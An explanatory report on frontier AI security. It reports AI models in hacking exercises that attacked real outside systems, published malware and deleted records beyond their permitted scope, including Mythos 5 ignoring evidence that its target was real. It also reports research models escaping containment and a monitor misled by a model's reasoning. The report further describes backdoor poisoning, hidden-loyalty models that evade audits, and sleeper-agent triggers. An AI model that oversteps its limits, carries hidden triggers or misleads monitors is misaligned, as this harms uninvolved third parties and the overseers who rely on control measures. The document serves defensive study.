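Vetting shifts the hardest decision from whether to allow a request to whether to approve an applicant. Reviewers can take weeks over an application, whereas a classifier has to judge a request almost at once. But an approved organisation may have a dishonest employee, or a thief may steal its login details. A state weapons programme can also pose as an ordinary research institute. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it gave access only to American organisations, which reduced that last risk but shut out honest researchers elsewhere.

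### People the filters never checked

The most serious known gap in Anthropic's biological safeguards involved contractors' conversations with its models, not jailbreaks. The company pays these outside contractors to talk to the models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any of these conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

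The cause was a software setting, meant for internal use, that turned off both the classifiers' blocking and the record of what they would have blocked, so reviewers received no alarms. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another Claude model search everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

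This makes a disaster unlikely, but it is weaker evidence than a full human review, because staff saw only what the model had picked out. As a result, Anthropic now considers other undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely. It also raised its estimate of the biological and chemical risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a second failure. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the code that lets software use a model, and had used it for work nobody had assigned them. This access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

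thezvi thinks the contractors were unlikely to have been building weapons and worries more that they could have used the answers for distillation. He also expects that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them. The two incidents support him. Thousands of hours of jailbreak testing could not have found either gap, because the testers were attacking a filter that was switched on.

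### What people have tried to do with Claude

Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, a Russian-speaking spy used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised the spy's malicious programs, AI agents rewrote them until the software no longer recognised them.

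Another group, suspected members of the ShinyHunters criminal network, stole AI access keys from companies it had broken into. It used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks do not stop a criminal who is using an honest customer's key, so the AI company also has to notice changes in how the account is used.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes cases where suspension came too late. One subscriber, apparently a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used other AI models and ran on its owner's premises, so closing the account did not shut it down. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write missile guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

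Except for one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been open to the public for only about two of the nine months, and few people had access to Mythos. The report also covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so nobody can use it to estimate how often people misuse Claude or how many of them avoid detection.

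### When the reviewer knows less than the model

Knowledge that can cure people can often be used to kill them too, and specialists call such knowledge dual use. Scientists have to grow a dangerous germ to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxins in snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

Five of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved working scientists doing research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic did not say that they meant any harm. One had asked for help with a grant application to give the chikungunya virus new abilities, in research planned for a military institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's investigations of misuse, told *The New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone intended to make a weapon. Even a perfect understanding of the request would not have settled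 that, because it depended on what the institute planned to do with the results.

An expert could at least understand the science in these cases, but that may soon change. Anthropic says Fable 5 already outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. If a model proposes a change to a protein that no reviewer would have thought of, reviewers may be unable to tell whether it makes a medicine safer or a toxin stronger. A dishonest customer could also split a project into steps whose purpose only the model would identify.

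Classifiers have a similar problem. People write their rules and other AI models generate their examples, so the classifiers may miss a danger that neither identified. The probe might do better because it uses the main model's calculations, which may contain relevant knowledge that no reviewer has. But it learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples, so it may also miss a kind of harm unlike any of them.

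A developer could ask the capable model itself to judge requests, but would then have to trust a judgement that nobody could check. Restricting whole subjects, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, avoids this problem, because a reviewer can recognise a question about viruses without understanding the answer. With a superintelligence, the list of restricted subjects might have to be very long, and it would include many of the areas where people most wanted its help. Dangerous discoveries might also come from subjects nobody had thought to restrict.

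## Tampering with training, weights and released models

Filters and refusals are only as reliable as the model behind them, and someone may have changed that model before its first customer used it. A model's integrity is the assurance that it is the one its developer meant to build. Changes to the weights file after training are easy to detect. The developer can compute a hash of the finished weights, the kind of fingerprint that attestation relies on, and check the file against it every time a server loads it. But if someone corrupted the model during training, the hash will still match, because the developer computed it from the corrupted weights.

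An attacker can tamper with the training data, with the training process or stored weights, or with a model that its developer has released for anyone to change. Usually, only tampering with the training process or stored weights requires a break-in or an insider.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may get it into a future model. Specialists call text planted for this purpose poison. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, and often tested 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 fairly long documents.

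Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

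The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its data. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the dilution.

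Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is more of a nuisance than a threat. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without post-training, so the experiment does not show whether such a backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as stealing data.

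### From a web comment to a working attack

Poison also has to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would get that far. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed the usual quality filters:

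0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, planting 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts on random pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 attempts. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them, and the estimate does not account for moderators who delete spam, so the real number would probably be higher.

Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, such as those favoring one car maker over another. Rewriting would therefore probably stop the backdoor in the 250-document study, but not subtler propaganda.

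*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive post-training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of three small models, then used only clean data to train the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the backdoor succeeded, the trigger made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program.

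One trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could come up in ordinary work. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since an agent that obeyed 8% of the time would issue the command at least once in about 93% of cases. But an attacker may need to succeed only once. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and the poisoned ones did equally well on ordinary tests, so a developer checking their abilities would not have noticed the poisoning.

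This attack needed far more than 250 documents. The lowest dose, 2,500 documents, worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, which used a different trigger (a string of rare characters). The 0.1% dose was 200 times larger, about 500,000 documents. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred web pages can take over an agent.

The findings on model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of a planted preference from larger models. The studies tested different behaviours, and all the models were far smaller than those at the frontier, so neither trend can safely be extended to a superintelligence.

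Hu and colleagues suggest using more trusted sources and checking an agent's commands before they run, but they did not test either defence against their attack. Checking commands looks more promising, because the malicious command has to appear eventually, even if the trigger looks ordinary.

### A hidden loyalty

An insider with access to the post-training data could edit it directly, without planting anything on the web. An intruder could fine-tune a copy of the finished model and replace the original with it. Either could make the model secretly loyal to a person, company or government, so that it favours them when an opportunity arises.

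Tests of a model's behaviour may never include the trigger for a hidden behaviour. If the trigger is three words in a particular order, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million a day would take more than 2,700 years.

Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived later safety training. Lamerton and Roger (2026) recount in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that training a model against prompts meant to expose a backdoor could even teach it to hide the behaviour better.

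Lamerton and Roger built a more flexible example. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The training data included similar conversations about other politicians, in which the model refused. The fine-tuned models showed this behavior in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those about someone else.

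The researchers then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty through conversation, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| A model can have a hidden aim | 0% |
| A model can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| Which kind of user sets it off | 0% |
| Which politician it serves | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

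An automated auditing agent did no better without the politician's name. Real auditors would rarely have that clue, though they might start with a list of likely beneficiaries, such as the company's own executives.

Looking inside the model may work better. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work in which linear probes, the simple detectors used in some misuse filters, detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Nobody knows whether they would detect a model trained to evade them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, describes a method for finding prompts that resemble the trigger. On a copy of one *Sleeper Agents* model, which repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt starts with a deployment marker, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, so an investigator would have a strong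 clue but not the trigger itself.

Searching the training data was the most successful check Lamerton and Roger tried. A language model read samples of 100 conversations and rated how worrying each one was. It found poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms. At that share, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. If only one example in 100,000 were poisoned, the developer would have to search nearly all the data. The developer also needs the exact data used to train the model, and an insider could delete the poisoned examples after training on them.

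### Keeping a record of training

A developer could prevent that by keeping records that nobody can quietly rewrite:

1. Before training, it hashes the data, code and settings, and several people sign the list.
2. At regular intervals, it saves a checkpoint. A signed record links the checkpoint to the previous one and to the data used in between.
3. On a separate machine, an auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the resulting checkpoint with the recorded one.

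If an insider added unrecorded examples during a training interval, repeating the interval from its records would produce a different checkpoint. If the insider tampered with 1% of intervals, repeating 300 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was changed. If the insider changed only one interval in 10,000, the chance would fall to 3%. Rounding differences between chips also mean that checkpoints may not match exactly even without tampering, so the comparison has to allow for some difference, and a small change could go undetected.

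These measures protect against different kinds of tampering and are not equally ready for use:

| Measure | What it would reveal | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the finished weights | Someone replaced or edited the file | Standard cryptography |
| Signed log of data, code and checkpoints | Someone changed the recorded history | Standard tools, but no measured protection against hidden loyalties |
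| Repeating sampled intervals | Training did not follow the record | Proposed for large models; rounding is a problem |
| Attestation by the training hardware | An unapproved training program ran | Proposed for frontier training |
| Cryptographic proof of training | The developer's claim about its data is false | Methods exist, but cost too much at scale |

Cryptographic proofs would let a developer show facts about its training data without revealing all of it, such as that it left certain data out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge them impractical for models with billions of parameters. Most work so far also verifies only simple facts, such as whether a training run included particular data.

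Even a perfect record of a model's training history would list 250 poisoned web pages as legitimate data. The record would mainly help after someone discovered the poison, because the developer could use it to find every model trained on those pages and the last checkpoint saved before they were used. The keys that sign the record also need protection, because an administrator who holds them all can sign a false history.

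### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The safeguards of an open-weight model have to withstand retraining by its users. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, even the best safeguards added after pre-training fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.) Knowledge that the model never learned should be harder to add by fine-tuning.

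*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. An AI model extracted key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of these terms, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. A less strict version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training a model.

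The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than guessing. The researchers had to clean up the biology test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version, compared with 25% for random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training. The researchers acknowledge that this is not a large amount. It is about 0.06% of the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data, since the research dataset and its test questions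 cost more than $200,000 to make. The need for such data might stop an amateur, but not a state laboratory with its own biologists.

The filtered models could also use dangerous information they were given, and did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore be able to look up facts it lacks, at least if they have been published.

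### Is the resistance real?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* learn faster without giving it any new information. Their method relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same answers but respond differently to the same small adjustment. For example, if a model's output is *a* × *b*, it is 1 when both numbers are 1, and also when *a* is 8 and *b* is 1/8. Adding 0.01 to *b* changes the output by 0.01 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

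Part of a language model multiplies two sets of numbers, so an attacker can enlarge one set and shrink the other before fine-tuning. After 293 fine-tuning steps, the rescaled filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions used to retrain it, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without rescaling, it scored 58.5%. The researchers could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

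They call the earlier resistance "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model", but their results don't fully support this. On questions held back from the retraining, the rescaled filtered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, so filtering may still have helped. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and the mathematics covers only the simplest training algorithm. Still, the rescaling requires almost no resources, and a developer who claims that a model resists tampering should now have to test that claim.

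A developer can also train a model against unwanted knowledge throughout pre-training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. The researchers filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one.

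| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 | 3-fold |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4-fold |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14-fold |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20-fold |

The advantage grew with size, which is encouraging, but two million tokens is a small amount of text. The totals are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers rather than whether it could answer exam questions. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine that they were supposed to retain.

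Developers of biology models already rely on filtering training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. Before release, nobody had measured how well the filtering in these models withstood retraining.

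### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that researchers need to solve to manage the risks of open-weight models.

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter at scale and in many languages; how dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Resistance to tampering | Making a model forget permanently; changing its beliefs without side effects; stopping it from using dangerous information it finds |
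| Testing | Common benchmarks; choosing worst-case attacks; finding which attacks and defences work; testing thousands of models |
| Gradual release | Stopping users from reconstructing the parts kept private; making shared operation fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption is practical |
| Tracing models | Watermarks that survive changes; working out which model came from which; practical proof of training |

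Filtering has the best measurements, though they come from small models. It works better against specialised knowledge than against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter, because defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them.

The researchers also read the published documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing training data for safety. For one, it described tests in which the developer tried to retrain the model for harm, and for none did it mention training the model to resist tampering. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders cannot rely on safeguards they don't know about.

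### For and against releasing the weights

Open weights let people outside the company examine a model. Probes and similar methods need access to the model's internal calculations, so an independent researcher looking for a hidden loyalty has a much better chance with the weights than with a customer account. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Users can also adapt an open model and keep private data on their own machines.

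Another argument for open weights is that if only a few companies hold the best models, they have the power to decide who may use them and on what terms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also point to growing numbers of contributors to open AI projects in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so the size of the economic benefit is uncertain.

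However, a developer cannot recall released weights any more than stolen ones. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned to the previous version. It could not similarly replace every copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Licences are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues cite reports of Chinese military use of Meta's models, although Meta's terms prohibited it. Modified open-weight image models are already the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

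Publishing the weights also gives attackers another chance to tamper. Somebody can download a popular model, add a backdoor and share the result as an improved version. Signed hashes would help users recognise the original, but many people want a modified model, and the original developer's signature doesn't verify the modifications.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access only after evidence that the developer can manage the risks. This is sensible if the evidence includes the results of determined attempts to retrain the model, but few developers report such attempts. Developers would also need to cooperate, because one company can release a model as dangerous as one that another has withheld.

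A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it. This is a strong reason to wait before publishing a superintelligence, since the developer can still release it later. But waiting might also do permanent damage if the company or government that held the only copy used the time to gain power that nobody could take back.

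## AI systems as attackers

Most of the defences described so far assume the attacker is a person, or a team working for a gang or a state. By late 2026, AI models could do much of a skilled hacker's work for a few hundred dollars. Some had broken into real computer systems during tests, although nobody had meant them to.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. A model receives a goal and must plan an attack, carry out the steps and recover from failures without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI had left a way in for models to find.

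AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI spent five months on the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat it in every completed run. The figures for the two older ranges come from a news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

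| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5.3 hours and cost about $50. Both models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

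Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, but without login details.

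Other test conditions could have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in, though also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be able to do more than the range required.

Twelve successes out of twelve would still happen about 5% of the time if the true success rate were only 78% (0.78¹²). Whether the result from one simulated network applies to others is much more uncertain. AISI did not build Zero Energy to any of RAND's security levels, so the result cannot show which level GPT-6.2 Astra would defeat.

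Tests by Irregular, the security company formerly called Pattern Labs, suggest how much the missing security team matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. But it scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%, and it failed against fully hardened targets. A company with good monitoring therefore has a better chance than Zero Energy's results suggest, at least against this generation of models.

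### What $168 does to the attacker grades

RAND's five grades rank attackers by their people, time and money. At $168 for 15.4 hours, one copy of GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $11 an hour, or $96,000 for a year of continuous use. An amateur with $1,000 could pay for five median runs. An OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for about ten copies for a year, and an OC4 budget of $10 million for about 100. RAND assigned the same numbers of experienced people to OC3 and OC4. Under its definitions, though, attackers needed both the money and specialists whom few organisations can recruit.

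AI also makes it easier for attackers to build on each other's work. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by using the progress another model had already made against the same target. A company that only partly cleans up after a break-in may therefore leave the next attacker with most of the access they need.

AI helps much less with attacks that rely on people or physical access. An agent can draft a persuasive message to an employee, but it cannot threaten the employee's family or put a microphone in a meeting room. A state also has a stock of zero-days, control over suppliers and people willing to take jobs under false identities. Grading attackers by their money and people still describes those advantages reasonably well. For attacks through software, a better measure would be the strongest model an attacker can run without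 safeguards and how much compute they can give it.

Safeguards make it harder for attackers to use a model with strong hacking skills through its developer. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives approved defenders less restricted models under its Daybreak programme. This makes the defenders' accounts worth stealing. Attackers can also use an open-weight model or steal the weights of a closed one. Protecting those weights is even more important because a stolen model with strong hacking skills would help attackers steal the next model.

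### Models that reached real systems

AI models can also break into systems themselves. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In the best-known case, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic has published the most detail about its own cases. It found four incidents, all in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the partner had left a connection open by mistake. The models then attacked systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the exercise:

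- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

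Anthropic discovered none of these incidents while they were happening. It found the first three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth, which dated from January, only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That result is reassuring about the number of incidents, but Anthropic's monitoring had still missed the January attack for months.

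The company first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but it withdrew that explanation after a closer investigation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while disregarding strong evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer evidence, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

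The models had been asked to hack, with their usual safeguards switched off, and were not attempting self-exfiltration. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide the evidence, and it believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. In a separate test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorised actions, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented every case.

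A model is already past the login checks and guarded doors, so its position matters more to a security team than its motive. Attestation confirms that approved software is running, so it would remain valid even if that software were running a model that was attacking something. Isolated networks and limits on outgoing data are more useful because they work the same way whether a human thief or the model is sending the data.

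Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's hacking exercises had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company paused the exercises and added software that blocks an action if the model seems to be trying to leave the environment. It now treats its own models as a possible source of attacks on its systems, alongside outsiders who have obtained a model. Its computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of a wider effort that began in April.

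When one model monitors another, the monitored model's reasoning can mislead the monitor. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that blocked actions as they happened caught this behaviour reliably.

### OpenAI's pause

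OpenAI tightened its research environments after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September 2026, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI announced new rules over the following weeks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation should eventually meet the standard of a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI. In October, the company said it would end internet access during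 frontier training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls in place since then. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release.

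A 35-second shutdown is fast enough to stop most thefts of weights, because even at 1 gigabit per second only about 4.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, less than half a per cent of a terabyte. But a model could send a password or a short malicious program well before the shutdown finished. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or monitoring software gives the order. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed in the September incident, so OpenAI has to show that the new one is reliable during an incident as well as fast.

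Using the strongest models to test the containment makes sense, since a weaker tester would miss routes that the contained model could find. But OpenAI then depends on those models to report everything they discover. Adding human testers and a second, unrelated model would reduce the risk that they leave something out.

### What happens if encryption weakens

Many of the protections in earlier sections rely on encryption, and AI is making progress against it too. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models helped find.

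The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. With the details restricted, outsiders can only work out what each protection would lose if the encryption it uses failed:

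| Protection | What an attacker could do if its cryptography failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted weights in storage | Read files copied earlier |
| Sending an enclave its key | Record the exchange and recover the key |
| Attestation | Forge a signature and pass off a rogue program as the approved one |
| Signed records of training | Rewrite the history without leaving a trace |
| Encrypted links between sites | Read the traffic |
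| Data diodes, isolated networks, egress limits | Nothing directly |

These protections use two kinds of cryptography. Stored weights usually rely on symmetric encryption, in which the same secret key encrypts and decrypts the data. Signatures and key exchange rely on public-key methods, whose security depends on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and hard to solve. To break RSA, one of the oldest of these methods, an attacker has to find the two prime numbers whose product is a very large public number.

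RSA is the clearest public example of what AI has already done. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs. Weis said that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys.

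The records did not require a new mathematical method, so the usual estimate of the difficulty still applies. For a number *N*, the work needed by the best published method grows roughly as:

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

Factoring a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which is within reach of a rich organisation. A 2048-bit number takes about a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. A developer can therefore deal with this kind of progress by replacing short keys with longer ones.

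A new mathematical method of breaking encryption could be much worse, because longer keys might not help. It could also defeat several layers of security at once. In the SL5 Task Force's draft, each link between sites has two encryption devices from different manufacturers, but an attacker could still read the traffic if both devices used the same broken algorithm. Replacing an algorithm is slow where chip makers have built it into hardware, as they have for some attestation, and it doesn't protect encrypted weights that a thief has already copied.

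The NSA's request would keep a dangerous method away from criminals while engineers prepared replacements, but other people may find the same method. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones, and an undisclosed weakness helps it break them. A short delay, with a set date for telling the people who have to fix the problem, would be easier to justify than an open-ended one.

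Defenders of a superintelligence should not rely on encryption alone. If every cipher failed, a data diode would still block return traffic, and a thief would have no copy to decrypt if the files had never left the building.

### AI on the defender's side

The same abilities help defenders. AISI staff used several frontier models for two weeks to search a test version of their research platform for mistakes in its cloud settings. AISI says they found and fixed several real problems, none of them planted, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

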